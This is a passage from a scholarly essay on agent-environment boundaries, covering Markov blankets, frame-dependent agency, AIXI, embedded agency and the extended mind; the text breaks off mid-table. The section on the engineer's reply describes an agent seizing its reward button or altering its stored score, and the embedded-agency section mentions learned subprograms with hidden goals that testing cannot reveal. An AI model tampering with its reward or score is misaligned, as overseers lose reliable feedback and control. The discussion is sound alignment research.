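A simulation that Friston published in 2013 did the most to lead researchers to treat blankets as physical borders. Particles moved through a fluid and gathered into a clump. Friston treated the eight most densely connected elements as the inside and worked out their blanket, which surrounded them much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the forces were short-range, so anything that interacted with the inside had to be close to it. The result also depended on the threshold for counting two particles as connected, and on counting only the electrochemical forces between them.

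Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people read the map but, unlike rivers, are not objects in the landscape. They accuse some of Friston's followers of confusing such aids with real objects. Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues, for instance, described their method in 2019 as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

Defenders of a more realist view have several replies. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the critics' account of what blankets are. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a modelling tool. But they object to a sharp division between tools and real things, and propose a continuum instead.

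They could mean that a blanket is like a contour line on a map. Nobody will find the line on the hillside, but the places it joins really are at the same height. A blanket could similarly represent a real pattern of dependence without being a membrane. Researchers can test such a pattern by intervening, for example by cutting the nerve from the muscle and checking whether the hammer still affects the spinal cells. This reply is persuasive, but it supports only a modest claim, because a system may have as many blankets as it has variables to put inside one, just as a landscape has a contour line for every height.

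Hohwy has suggested counting only blankets around systems that minimise free energy, or that minimise it the most. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that too many systems qualify. One study described a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, as minimising free energy, and another described the Earth's climate as having a blanket. A thermostat would have one too, since the temperature reading and the heater's setting separate its switch from the room. Having a blanket therefore doesn't distinguish the bacterium from these systems. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that even readers who accept Friston's version of the concept have reason to doubt that it can do what its supporters claim.

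*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) defends the idea differently. To learn from its actions, an organism has to distinguish changes it causes from changes it only observes, so it needs some representation of its own boundary. A person who feels a jolt through a stick, for example, has to work out whether they pushed the stick into something or something struck it. On this view, the blanket depends on the observer, but the observer can be the organism itself. The boundary is then a real part of how the organism thinks, although the organism may still place it differently for different tasks.

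### Agency relative to a frame

If a modeller has to choose the variables before finding a boundary, the modeller's choices may also settle what counts as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues but separate having a goal from adjusting behaviour to pursue it, which gives four properties. They argue that judging whether a system has each property requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

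The first property is having a boundary. We can draw a thermostat's boundary around the wall unit alone or include the heater, and we can draw a person's boundary with or without the stick. Jiang found that a learner's best policy can change with the boundary, which is another reason to think these choices matter.

Next, the system must be the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from outside the wall, even though we could describe falling over as something the wall does. To decide such cases more carefully, Abel and colleagues use *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper in which Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed, roughly, that an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues represent the situation as a causal model, a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and look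 for parts that would adapt in this way. They note that the result depends on which variables the model includes.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can depend on what the model of it includes. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so in a model of only the finished device, the thermostat doesn't adapt and is not an agent. Now suppose the model also includes the thermostat's design. Engineers who knew that the device would control a cooler would have given it the opposite rule, so in this larger model the rule does respond to what the thermostat's actions achieve. Both models are accurate, but the first covers only how the finished thermostat behaves, while the second also covers why it has the rule it does.

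The third property, having a goal, is hard to establish because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the command for 20 degrees could have the goal of giving that command, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Research on inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. Researchers rule out such answers by adding principles that the behaviour itself doesn't supply, such as a preference for simple explanations.

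The fourth property, adapting, depends on which changes in behaviour count. A thermostat adapts if giving different outputs at different temperatures is enough, but not if adapting means changing its response to the same temperature, because that response is always the same.

Barandiaran and colleagues can answer part of this because they look inside the system for the processes that keep it going, rather than inferring goals from behaviour alone. A bacterium has these processes and a rock does not, so the possibility of inventing a goal for the rock doesn't threaten their account. Abel and colleagues could reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as keeping going. When a bacterium divides, for example, we could say that it has succeeded in continuing or that it no longer exists.

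### Whether a chosen frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but a choice isn't necessarily arbitrary. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Speed depends on the frame, but once we choose a frame, the speed is determined. Similarly, once we fix what a thermostat's causal model contains, whether the thermostat adapts is a fact about the thermostat.

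In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures, or "animats", to catch small falling blocks and avoid larger ones. Each animat had one or two sensors, two motors, and up to four hidden units between them. The researchers traced what had directly caused each movement. Hidden units made up a larger share of the causes in animats with one sensor than in those with two, at least among the minority of one-sensor populations that learned the task well. The researchers had decided beforehand which units were sensors, hidden units and motors. Given those decisions, they could measure, correctly or incorrectly, how far an action came from within the animat.

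Some frames are also better than others, because how well a frame serves our purpose depends on the facts. Abel and colleagues mention Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so is useful. They suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If we treat a rock as wanting to convince us that it is a rock, we can predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from physics. If we treat a blind person and their stick as one unit, we may predict well how the person crosses a room, but badly what they will do if offered a better stick.

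The comparison with speed is limited, however, because physicists have a precise definition of a frame and a rule for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have neither. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof. Some of their claims are also weaker than their conclusion. They say that in some cases two reasonable sets of causal variables lead to different conclusions about the source of an action, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. Both claims could be true even if some systems, perhaps including bacteria, are agents in every frame that explains them well.

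Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They write that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection would succeed if any frame were as good as any other. But a feature can be objective even if it involves a relation to something else, as when a thermostat is heavier than a bacterium.

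Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory and leaves the kind of information unchanged, so its input can be worked out from its output, apart from noise. A Class II system transforms its input irreversibly by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's own activity. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent.

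Their treatment of thermostats suggests that this doesn't remove the observer's choices. They list "classical on/off thermostats" as an example of Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch fully on or off, as an example of Class II. One could defend the difference if the second kind remembers whether it is already on. But even the simple on/off thermostat is ambiguous. It looks like Class II if its input is the temperature, which can't be worked out from whether the heater is on, but like Class I if its input is whether the room is too cold, which the heater's state reveals perfectly. The classification depends on the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues found for agents.

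Frame-dependence mostly describes what designers already do, so accepting it changes little for them. But it means they cannot check a boundary against the system to see whether it is the right one. Two engineers who choose different frames can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they have built an agent. Abel and colleagues leave the question of how to choose a frame for later work.

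### Two coupled systems

In 1995 Randall Beer, who studies simple simulated and robotic creatures, published an influential account of behaviour that gives the boundary less importance. He treated an agent and its environment as two *dynamical systems*, meaning systems whose present state determines how they change, and coupled them so that each affects the other. Barandiaran and colleagues start from a pair of equations with the same form. Beer still defined agents, in words that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, as embodied systems that pursue goals "in continuous long-term interaction with the environment". But in his approach the two coupled systems also form a single larger system, and behaviour is a property of that larger system.

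A heater that adjusts its power gradually makes the point. Let e be how far the room is above its target temperature, and h how far the heater's power is above the level that would just balance the loss of heat. In suitable units, suppose that

dh/dt = −e

de/dt = h

If we hold the room at one degree above the target, the heater's power falls steadily without end, and if we hold the power a little too high, the temperature rises steadily without end. When the two affect each other, the temperature instead swings above and below the target about every 6.3 units of time. Neither the heater nor the room swings on its own, so the rhythm comes from their interaction.

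The equations don't even show which parts to separate. Define two new quantities, p = h + e and q = h − e. The same behaviour then follows from

dq/dt = −p

dp/dt = q

These equations have exactly the same form as before, although p and q each mix the heater with the room. We prefer the original division because we can see, buy and replace a heater, but the mathematics does not depend on that.

The bacterium fits Beer's approach well. *E. coli* swims towards food by changing how its whip-like flagella rotate as the concentration of food rises or falls. Barandiaran and colleagues note that it cannot detect its own position, only a rising or falling intensity. If the food were spread evenly through the water, a bacterium with the same chemistry would swim in no particular direction. "Swimming towards food" therefore describes the bacterium and its surroundings together. A researcher can treat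 the stick in the same way, as a third system coupled to the person and the ground, without deciding whether it belongs with the person or the ground.

Someone building a controller eventually has to draw a boundary between what they can change and what they must take as given. A heating engineer, for example, can change how the thermostat responds but not the weather. The engineer also has to divide the continuous exchange described by the coupled equations into separate observations and actions before using the reinforcement learning methods that improve a policy round by round.

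### Optimisation without an agent

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* removes the usual boundary between the thing that optimises and the thing being optimised. Flint defines an *optimising system* as the whole arrangement, so when builders put up a house, the system includes both the builders and the bricks. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it along the way.

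One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. Builders similarly put a wall back up the next day if somebody knocks it down overnight. But when billiard balls are in motion, moving one of them slightly is likely to change where they all come to rest.

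By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. Flint sees a continuous range between the two cases and doesn't need to say where agency begins.

A thermostat with its heater and room also qualifies. If the room can start anywhere from 5 to 20 degrees and always ends between 19 and 20, the target covers one fifteenth of the range. The system recovers if someone briefly opens a window. A bacterium in water with a patch of food qualifies if it reliably reaches the patch, and so does a person using a stick to knock fruit from a tree. The person can pick the stick up again if they drop it, and we don't have to decide whether the stick is part of the person.

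Flint's definition still requires someone to choose where the whole system ends, since he describes it as physically closed and real rooms lose heat to the street. Someone must also choose which features define the target. The air in a heated room never settles into one arrangement of molecules, so the room reaches a small target only if we describe it by its temperature. The definition is also not generally accepted. *Defining optimization* reports that researchers have yet to agree on a formal definition of an optimising system, although people feel they know one when they see it.

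Designers lose the most under this approach, because a system that isn't divided into agent and environment has no observations, actions or policy. A contractor who knows only that a building site tends to produce a house still doesn't know whom to instruct. Flint offers two measures that restore some of what designers lose. *Duality* is how separable the part that does the optimising is from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target.

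A robot moving a vase copes if someone shifts the vase, but small damage to its circuits can stop it, and changing a few numbers in its memory will send the vase somewhere else. A tree keeps growing after losing a branch, but Flint sees no sense in asking which part of it does the optimising. Changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells. A thermostat is more like the robot, since cutting one wire disables it and turning a dial changes its target. A designer could therefore find a useful boundary by disturbing parts of a system and seeing which ones it can repair and which ones redirect it. The boundary would be a matter of degree, sharp for the thermostat and faint or absent for the tree.

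## Agents that are part of their environment

A designer can disturb a thermostat from outside to find its boundary, but an agent that plans for itself is part of the world it has to model. A complete model of that world would have to include the agent, its decisions and the machinery that makes them, and the standard model leaves out all three. The difficulty is easiest to see in an ideal agent that takes the standard model to its limit.

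### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a reinforcement learning agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In round k it chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

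Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, m is the last round, and the round brackets show what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that would turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards under consideration, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program's weight halves with every extra bit. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima average this reward over what the environment might send back, assuming the agent also chooses the best action in every later round. The argmax picks the action with the highest result.

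Suppose one round remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 digits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80 per cent likely. If the shorter program is correct, pressing the left button earns 1 and the right button earns nothing. If the longer one is correct, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 5. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the right button, so AIXI presses the right button.

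The formula places AIXI outside the world it acts in. Actions enter each program q as inputs, so q computes what the environment sends back but not what AIXI does. AIXI can learn that touching a live wire leads to no further reward, but none of its hypotheses can describe the current changing how it makes decisions. The hypotheses can't contain AIXI either, because they are all computable, and no ordinary program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

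### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) build on the same comparison in *Embedded Agency*. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is part of her environment and made of the same material. They think that AIXI gives a good account of how Alexei works, but that nobody has a comparable account of Emmy.

| Alexei, outside the game | Emmy, inside her world | What Emmy's theory has to explain |
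|---|---|---|
| The game turns his button presses into pictures | Her choice is one more event in the world | What it means to pick the best action |
| He can hold every possible game in his head | She is smaller than the world she has to model | How to learn without a complete model |
| He never has to change | She can improve herself or build a successor | How to trust something more capable than she is |
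| He can treat himself as a single unit | She consists of parts | How to stop the parts working at cross purposes |

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these problems overlap. Emmy can improve herself, for example, only because she consists of parts that she can change.

### Five dollars or ten

The problem of choice arises even when an agent knows everything about its situation. Suppose an agent can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which hands over the note it picks. It spends a fixed time looking for a proof that taking the 5 pays more than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

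One would expect the search to fail, so the agent would take the 10. But let P be the statement "If the agent takes the 5 it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10 it gets nothing."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
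4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by following the same steps.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Everything the agent proves is true, including the claim that taking the 10 would get it nothing. That claim is true only because the agent takes the 5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and the agent would have taken the 10 if it had run out of time before finding the proof.

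Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent could look for any proof about what each note is worth, starting with the shortest, and act on the first it finds. That works here, but if the world's program is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be the misleading one. An agent could instead use probabilities to calculate how much money it can expect given that it takes the 10. If it already knows that it will take the 5, the calculation divides zero by zero.

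A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. Suppose an agent always goes left at a fork and believes it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect disaster on the right, because it imagines going there with damaged circuits. An agent that occasionally tries each action at random can also learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. A policy of stealing would cost it the job, but a single random theft might go unpunished, and the agent would then wrongly learn that stealing is safe.

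### A large world, a successor and many parts

Emmy can't store an exact model of her world, because it would have to include a model of herself as large as she is. This undermines the usual theory of learning from evidence, in which a learner starts with many hypotheses and rules out the false ones. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the truth is not among the hypotheses, the learner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that a coin lands heads 75 per cent or 25 per cent of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75 per cent, and each tail divides them by three. After four more heads than tails, the odds are 81 to 1, and a later run of tails reverses them. The learner will become almost certain of one possibility, then the other, again and again.

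Sometimes an agent cannot have an accurate model of its environment, however much memory it has. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently.

Trusting a successor is hard for a related reason. An agent that could predict each of its successor's decisions would have little need of the successor, so it has to trust some decisions it can't predict. People do something similar when they plan the route to a new city and leave the details of the drive to their later selves. This trust is hard to formalize. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts its own proofs, it becomes inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. But an agent that trusts its future self without a reason may put off a task forever, since it can always do it later.

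The problem of parts arises when an agent searches for a solution and finds a program that pursues a goal of its own. Evolution favoured organisms that reproduce, and it produced people, who want many other things. Testing such a program from outside may not reveal its goal. Demski and Garrabrant take the simple case of a program that should print only the digit 1. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be sure from its output alone that a program will never do this, one would have to watch it for a time that grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

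### The boundary or the idealisation

Nobody could run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that its difficulties still matter for real agents, because a theorist studies an abstract model to understand a phenomenon, whether or not anyone will run it. They object that Emmy has to solve different problems from Alexei's, so an approximate solution to his problems is not enough for her.

Some of her difficulties don't depend on the boundary between agent and environment. A chess program has a clear interface but still can't store every possible game. Bounded optimality addresses that kind of limit by defining the goal as the best program a given machine can run, and it keeps the boundary between program and environment. Conflict among an agent's parts also occurs inside the boundary, wherever a designer draws it. These problems are objections to AIXI's unlimited computation and lack of parts,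 but not to its boundary.

The choice between 5 and 10 dollars does have a boundary between the agent and the world. The agent gives one of two outputs and receives money in return. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who describes the problem and then tries out different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. This division is sound as a tool for the designer, who can see from outside that an agent that takes the 10 ends up with 10 dollars. But it is unreliable as part of the agent's own picture of the world, because the agent has no way to apply it to itself while deciding.

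People are also part of the world they act in, yet they take the 10 dollars without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that humans make decisions in a way that nobody yet fully understands. They suspect that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and they hope that better ones would both clear up the puzzle and help people build reliable AI systems. If they are right, explaining intelligence and building it require the same new concepts, which would count against the separation thesis. So far, they have described what these concepts must do but have not supplied them.

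### Predicting one's own actions

Researchers had long assumed that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent, but Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody had analysed in detail the most direct repair, which they call *joint AIXI*. Ordinary AIXI searches for a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, whereas joint AIXI searches for a program that outputs the entire history, including the agent's actions. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as something the world's laws might explain.

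This change can spoil a very easy prediction. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely many times, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because "the reward copies the action" is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed share of the initial weight. If the program for that hypothesis were 20 bits long, ordinary AIXI would always give the correct run a probability of at least about one in a million.

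A small correction to joint AIXI's probabilities restores much of what it loses. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Suppose it gives 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 for the possibility that the history ends. Rescaling the two reward probabilities to add up to 1 raises the correct one to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, the predictions approach certainty in every environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever the agent does. Together, the two results imply that joint AIXI erred in the copying environment by continuing to expect the history to end, rather than by expecting the wrong reward.

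Neither result shows whether joint AIXI would behave well. The sequences on which it fails are worst cases that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter had to allow for them because joint AIXI's own choices are also harder to compute than anything its hypotheses cover, but joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence. They also doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. The common belief that AIXI cannot work when it is part of its environment therefore still lacks a proof.

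An older approach gives AIXI a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device themselves. It answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. The oracle lets AIXI include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, although it still assumes unlimited computation.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on both ideas to study agents that have to predict one another. Each agent forms beliefs about *universes*, which specify both its own behavior and that of everything else. If an agent gives the true universe some initial probability, its predictions converge on the truth, even while the other agents are still learning. It is hard to find a set of universes that contains agents reasoning about the same set.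 Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable sets exist, using reflective oracles and a new construction.

An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let p be the probability that the copies choose alike. Cooperating yields an average of 3p, and refusing yields p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better when p is above about 71 per cent. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will always refuse, because refusing yields more whatever the other does.

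Meulemans and colleagues argue that we should expect such links between agents when simpler universes get more weight. If an agent and its partner each need 100 digits to describe but share most of their code, a universe containing both might need only 110 digits instead of 200. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, so it treats that universe as far more probable than one with two unrelated agents.

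This way of choosing is controversial. *Evidential* decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while *causal* decision theory counts only what the action causes, and choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential theory partly because it opens new routes to cooperation, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks such cooperation is a mistake. They also have a practical reason, which is that today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

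Their agents also bring the boundary back when they plan. The sets of possible actions and observations stay fixed throughout. To compare policies, an agent sets aside its prediction of its own behaviour, puts a candidate policy π in its place, and keeps its predictions ρ of what follows each action:

probability of a history = product over all rounds of π(action | past) × ρ(observation | past, action)

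The second factor is an environment in the standard sense. It is defined only if the agent gives every possible action some probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". If an action had zero probability, the agent would have to divide zero by zero to evaluate it, as in the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. But Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example still applies. If an agent is almost certain to go left, it will judge going right by the few universes in which it does, and those universes may be strange in other ways.

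### An agent as a patch of the world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, begin with a world and place the agent inside it. Their theory covers worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet patterns on the grid can carry out any computation. The agent is an *automaton*, a simple machine made of input cells, output cells and a finite set of internal cells. One rule turns the inputs and the internal state into outputs, and another updates the internal state.

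Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this arrangement can reproduce the standard model if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal ones over the chosen period. A single internal cell needs 8 input cells for one step and 24 for two. The automaton then counts as an agent with a memory, and the rest of the grid counts as an environment that it only partly observes. The laws of the grid determine the boundary, much as a network of probabilities determines a Markov blanket.

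But every finite patch of the grid has a ring of cells around it, even a patch where nothing ever happens. The theorem gives any patch a boundary, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other patches. It also covers damage to the agent, which the standard model leaves out. A stray pattern that destroys the automaton is another input, and the update rule determines what remains. The boundary is still there after the collision, but the patch inside it may no longer do anything useful.

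Being part of the world also limits the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of internal cells sets an upper bound on an automaton's capacity, so it can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, an automaton with ten black-or-white cells has 1,024 possible states, so if its inputs never change, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. Simon's counter needs a separate state for each number for the same reason. Adding cells raises the limit, but the automaton always has fewer cells than the world it is part of.

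To measure how well an agent uses its capacity, they propose *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The score is how much K for the agent's future falls when its past is given. If the future takes 1,000 digits to describe from scratch and 200 given the past, the score is 800. An agent that always presses the same button scores close to zero because its future is already simple to describe. An agent that tosses a coin also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent's capacity limits the score it can reach.

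Nobody can compute K in general, so the researchers use prediction errors as a substitute and compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it. They show that an agent does worse on this measure if it stops learning. This follows partly from the definition, since the score is zero when the two predictors are the same. In their experiment, a neural network chose actions and observed only those actions. Networks whose layers were all linear maintained their scores, and deeper ones did better, while a network with the usual nonlinear units failed to maintain its score. This is evidence about which networks can keep learning, but we can learn little from it about embedded agents because the test had no outside world.

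| Account | Where the agent is | What remains of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Outside every environment it considers | All of it |
| Joint AIXI, and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues | In the same hypotheses as the environment | Fixed actions and observations, and a separate environment for planning |
| Lewandowski and colleagues' automaton | In a patch of the world's cells | The ring of cells around the patch |
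| Orseau and Ring's most extreme model (2012) | In some of the data of the environment's own computation | Almost nothing |

Wyeth and Hutter say the last of these models seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Flint's optimising systems have a similar drawback for designers, who need to know what they can change.

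### The engineer's reply

An engineer can accept the puzzles and still reply that systems built on the standard model work. Meulemans and colleagues agree that single-agent reinforcement learning, combined with training on large amounts of data, has made AI systems much better at mathematics and programming. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect a real machine to pass up 10 dollars, and they mostly avoid linking their puzzles to particular failures.

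*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulated agents, like the program that plays Atari games, are usually insulated in many respects from the world they act in. This helps to explain their success. The reply holds as long as engineers can maintain that separation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is weaker when the environment contains other learners, because it improves a policy using past experience, which may no longer apply once the others have adapted. This happened to the delivery robot at the doorway. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the most impressive results with several agents come from purely competitive games or purely cooperative tasks. Situations that mix the two, such as negotiations, remain unsolved. An engineer could treat all the agents as one, but only if the same people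 control them all.

The reply also fails if an agent can reach its own reward. Sutton and Barto put the reward outside the agent because the agent shouldn't control it, but defining the reward as external doesn't prevent the agent from controlling it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine that AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever they like what it does. AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. Putting the button in a protected box wouldn't change this incentive.

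They find it more promising to have the box score plans in advance. Suppose that honest work would produce a reading of 10 and rewiring the box would produce 100. An agent that maximises the reading will rewire the box. If the current box instead scores each plan by its predicted results, it might give 10 to the work and 0 to the rewiring, and the agent will work. The designers still have to give the box the right standards, which is difficult, but the agent no longer gains by tampering with it.

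Physical damage is a problem for the standard model only in some cases. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulating an agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight. An engineer can fit this agent into the standard model by treating its eyes as part of the environment, as Sutton and Barto do with a robot's sensors. This doesn't work when the damage affects the computer that chooses the actions, as in the robot vacuum cleaner's collision.

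Demski and Garrabrant think the separation between agent and world is an approximation that will fail more often as AI systems become more capable. They present this as a judgement, not a measured trend. One reason to take it seriously is that a more capable agent can find ways around the interface that its designers did not think of. A chess program can't alter the record of its wins, but a program that writes and runs code on the computer where its score is stored may be able to alter that score.

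## When tools and memory lie outside the agent

A program that can change files on its own computer might tamper with its score, but it can also save useful notes for itself. People have long stored information outside their heads, and philosophers disagree about whether that information can be part of a person's mind. If it can, a boundary around the brain, or around a trained network, leaves out part of the system that does the thinking.

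### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers began the modern debate with *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes anything he may need. He looks up the address and walks there. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the written address guides his actions much as a stored memory guides hers.

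They did not count every written record as memory. Otto's notebook has four features that matter:

1. He uses it constantly, and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He trusts what he reads without checking it.
4. He accepted the information at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth was necessary. An encyclopaedia in a distant library would fail at least the first two.

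The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that using something, however closely, doesn't make it part of the user. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with a plant, which needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen although carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. The four features describe how Otto uses his notebook, so a critic can accept them all and still deny that the notebook is part of his memory.

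Clark and Chalmers also appeal to how we explain actions. We explain Inga's walk by what she wanted and believed. We could say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and then read it. But they think this adds a step that explains nothing, since Otto relies on his notebook as automatically as Inga relies on her memory. That is reasonable if we are asking why Otto went to 53rd Street. But a doctor studying Otto's disease has to separate the notebook from the brain, because the disease damages only the brain. The best place to draw the agent's boundary depends on what we want to explain, much as agency may depend on a frame.

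### A trail in a maze

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, avoid the question of membership. They ask how much less memory an agent needs inside it when its surroundings hold a record. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. In symbols, o is an artifact of o′ if, for some earlier time t′,

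P(observation at t′ was o′ | observation now is o) = 1

In their example, a reader called Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

They prove that anyone who records a history containing an artifact can leave out at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next. Let H be the full history, and H′ the same history without the observation that the artifact guarantees. Then

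I(next; H) = I(next; H′) + I(next; o′ | H′)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the information the missing observation would add to the rest. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and shows what the missing observation was. If a history of 100 observations contains ten artifacts, each showing a different observation, 90 observations are enough.

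The last step assumes that the artifact shows both what the earlier observation was and when it happened. Alice may not be able to tell from a folded corner which evening she folded it. The definition also covers things nobody would call a record. For example, if the second level of a game always follows the first, seeing the second level counts as an artifact of the first. The theorem is therefore more about redundancy in a history than about memory.

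The experiments are closer to the notebook. An agent had to find a hidden goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, and received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. Each cell had a faint pattern of random dots. The agent saw only the patterns in the area around it, and could not see walls, the goal or its own position. The simplest agents multiplied each pixel by a learned weight to estimate the value of each action. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights, and compared agents that could see a path on the floor with agents that could not. The table gives the average number of times an agent reached the goal, over 30 runs.

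| Visible on the floor | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
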